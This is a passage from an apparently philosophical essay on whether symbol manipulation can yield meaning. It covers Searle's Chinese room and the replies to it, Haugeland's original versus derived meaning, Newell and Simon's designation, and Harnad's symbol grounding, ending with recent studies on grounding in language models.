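Fodor accepted that thinking involves formal processing. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, quotes his "formality condition", that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he thought that most concepts get their content from "informational" relations to things in the environment. On this view, syntax explains how one thought leads to another, and a thought's connections with the world explain what it is about. This is a sensible division, and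 it keeps Haugeland's account of reasoning while giving up the idea that meaning comes from syntax.

### The Chinese room

Searle drew a stronger conclusion from a thought experiment aimed at Schank's story programs. He knew no Chinese, and he imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the characters by shape. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the characters he passes out answers. With these rules, his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. He understands the English stories but none of the Chinese ones, even though he does everything with the Chinese that a computer running the program would do.

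In a later summary, Searle reduced the argument to a few propositions:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not by itself sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

The conclusion follows because if running the right program were enough for a mind, it would be enough for mental contents, and then syntax would be sufficient for semantics after all. So the dispute is mainly about the third proposition, which Searle called a simple logical truth. The pq-system supports part of it, since the same strings allow different meanings. But it takes more argument to show that a vastly larger program, running on a real machine, couldn't understand anything, and Searle intended the room to supply that argument.

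People at Berkeley told Searle that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

That last step is a mistake. As Haugeland observed, one physical object can be several machines at once. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old pocket calculator, and the calculator can show at most eight digits even though the laptop can show more. Likewise, something may be true of a program a man runs in his head without being true of the man. McCarthy made the same objection, accusing Searle of confusing the mental qualities of one process with those of another process that the first one carries out.

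Searle had considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He objected that his opponents' only reason for saying the Chinese subsystem understands was that it gives the right answers, and he was questioning whether right answers show understanding. The objection is fair, because the systems reply explains how there could be understanding that the man lacks but gives no independent evidence that there is any. However, what Searle says the Chinese subsystem knows is only what the man knows about it, so he also assumes his conclusion.

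He also argued that if the system understands Chinese, his stomach might understand something too, because people can describe digestion as information processing. This argument is much less persuasive, because an interpretation has to make consistent sense of what a system does, and nobody has found a way to interpret digestion as a series of good answers to questions about restaurants.

The reply from Yale was to put the computer in a robot that has a camera, walks about and hammers nails. Searle said that this conceded his main point by adding causal relations with the world to symbol manipulation. He was right, and this is a problem for anyone who took Haugeland's motto as a complete theory of meaning. Searle then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of his Chinese characters come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing.

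That second answer doesn't address what the robot's supporters were claiming. They thought the robot's symbols are about the things they are connected to, whether or not anyone inside knows of the connection. Fodor replied to Searle along these lines in the same journal issue. He agreed that running a program isn't enough, but said Searle had shown only that a link running through a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of link. He admitted that nobody could yet say what the right kind was.

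Searle also compared a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which gets nobody wet. But some simulations do produce what they simulate, as when a calculator program on a laptop adds numbers. Searle would therefore need to show that understanding is more like rain than like addition.

### Original and derived meaning

Haugeland distinguished *original* meaning from derivative meaning, much as Searle distinguished what a person believes from what a German sentence means. A common objection to semantic engines is that their symbols, like smoke signals, have only derivative meaning.

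Haugeland treated this as a "hollow shell" objection, one that would apply to a machine however well it behaved. He compared it to saying that no drink made from coal tar could be wine, whatever it tasted like. A second kind of objection, that machines will never behave well enough, is like saying that nobody will ever make coal tar taste like wine. Haugeland thought the second kind was more likely to succeed against AI, because computers did best on tasks with a few well-defined considerations, and everyday good sense might not be like that. Language models have made the second kind much harder to defend, at least for conversation, so more now depends on whether their symbols have any meaning of their own.

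Haugeland thought that original meaning, if it isn't a gift from God, presumably depends on how a thing is built and how it is disposed to behave towards its environment. What is written in a book has no effect on how the book behaves. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them against attack, and change them when it met evidence against them. Haugeland thought this behavior would suggest that the opinions were the robot's own.

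Correct symbol manipulation would be good evidence of meaning, but it leaves some hard cases. If an engineer chose every one of a robot's opinions and wrote every routine for defending them, the robot looks more like a very elaborate book. Dretske's requirement that a state acquire its function through the system's own learning is one way to separate such a robot from one whose symbols have original meaning. Derived and original meaning may also mix. For example, a child learns the word "zebra" from other people and soon forms her own beliefs about zebras.

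### Would designation satisfy Searle?

Newell admitted that his knowledge level takes for granted that knowledge is about something. Saying that an agent knows the bridge is closed already assumes that its knowledge is about a bridge. He left explaining how to the symbol level, where a symbol designates an object by letting the system affect or respond to that object.

Searle demanded meaning that doesn't exist only in the minds of programmers and users. The lamp controller's symbol L2 seems to meet this demand, since its connection to the kitchen lamp doesn't depend on anyone reading it. Such connections can also remove some of the ambiguity in the pq-system. If each hyphen made a valve release a litre of water, that would be a reason to read the strings as being about litres.

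By Newell and Simon's definition, the symbol for a hamburger in the story program SAM didn't designate hamburgers, because it gave SAM no way to affect a hamburger or respond to one. It led only to other symbols, such as the parts of a script. Newell and Simon would therefore have had to agree with Searle that nothing in SAM was connected with hamburgers, though they could still have said that its symbols designated one another.

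Designation has two other shortcomings. First, the controller can use L2 to affect the lamp, but also the current in the wire, the moths at the kitchen window and the electricity bill, and the definition doesn't single out the lamp. Second, if someone plugs in a fan in place of the lamp, L2 then designates the fan. A person who still believed the lamp was lit would be wrong, but the definition doesn't explain how the controller could be wrong about what it had switched on.

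Searle wanted understanding as well. He said a computer that prints "4" when asked for two plus two has no idea that "4" means 4. The controller likewise has no information that lamps give light or that people need light to cook by. More sensors and more connected symbols would help, as they did for Dennett's improved thermostat, but it isn't clear that they would be enough for Searle. He held that a machine needs the causal powers of a brain, and compared producing thought with producing milk, which also depends on the right biochemistry. He allowed that other materials might have the same powers but didn't say what the powers were, so his account gives an engineer nothing to test. Designation can be tested, and it shows how a symbol can be connected with something without an interpreter, but it doesn't explain why the symbol should mean "lamp".

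### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned Searle's objection into a problem for researchers to solve. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, never to what they mean. An adult might still manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient languages, because she already has a language and knows what people tend to write about. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone with no first language. He asked how the meaning of symbols could be *grounded* in something other than more symbols.

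The usual answer was that symbols get their meaning by being connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this made the job sound much too easy, as if a finished reasoning system only needed a camera. Picking out a horse from everything else in view is a large part of what a mind does.

His own proposal has three stages.

| Stage | What the system has | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Icons | Internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses | Tell two horses apart and judge how similar they are |
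| Categories | Detectors for the features that distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them | Call a horse a horse |
| Symbols | Names of categories, combined into descriptions | Learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes |

Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes could recognise a zebra the first time she saw one, because "zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the detectors, because they are good at finding patterns, and that a symbolic system would combine the words.

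This goes beyond designation, because the name "horse" depends on a learned ability to tell horses from mules and donkeys, while L2 depends only on where a wire goes. It also avoids Searle's answer to the robot reply, in which the camera's output reached the man as more Chinese characters. Icons and detectors aren't symbols, so the man couldn't replace them just by shuffling characters. He could replace them by looking, but then he would see the horse.

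Some of the earlier difficulties return. A detector that also responds to donkeys at dusk could stand for horses and sometimes be wrong, or for horses and donkeys at dusk and always be right. Zebras are also an easy case, and it is much less obvious how to build "Tuesday" or "prime number" out of things people can see. Harnad proposed testing whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, but he accepted that passing wouldn't guarantee that anything has meaning for the system itself. He added that grounding matters for explaining minds, but that a machine such as an automated dictionary can be useful without it.

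In a note, Harnad wrote that the dictionary reader would be no better off with the whole of Chinese literature, which is close to the situation of a language model trained only on text. Recent evidence is mixed. In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried to pair words with pictures using only the similarities among the words and the similarities among the pictures, with no captions. This worked for many of the small sets of categories they tried, so the pattern of relations in text carries more information about the world than the dictionary example suggests. But the method still required pictures. In an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* the same year, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models agreed well with people on qualities such as how emotional a word is, less well on what can be seen, smelled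 or touched, and worst on what people do with their hands and feet. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings, as Harnad would have expected. Text therefore seems to give a model much of what people know about horses, with the largest gaps in what people learn by seeing and riding them.
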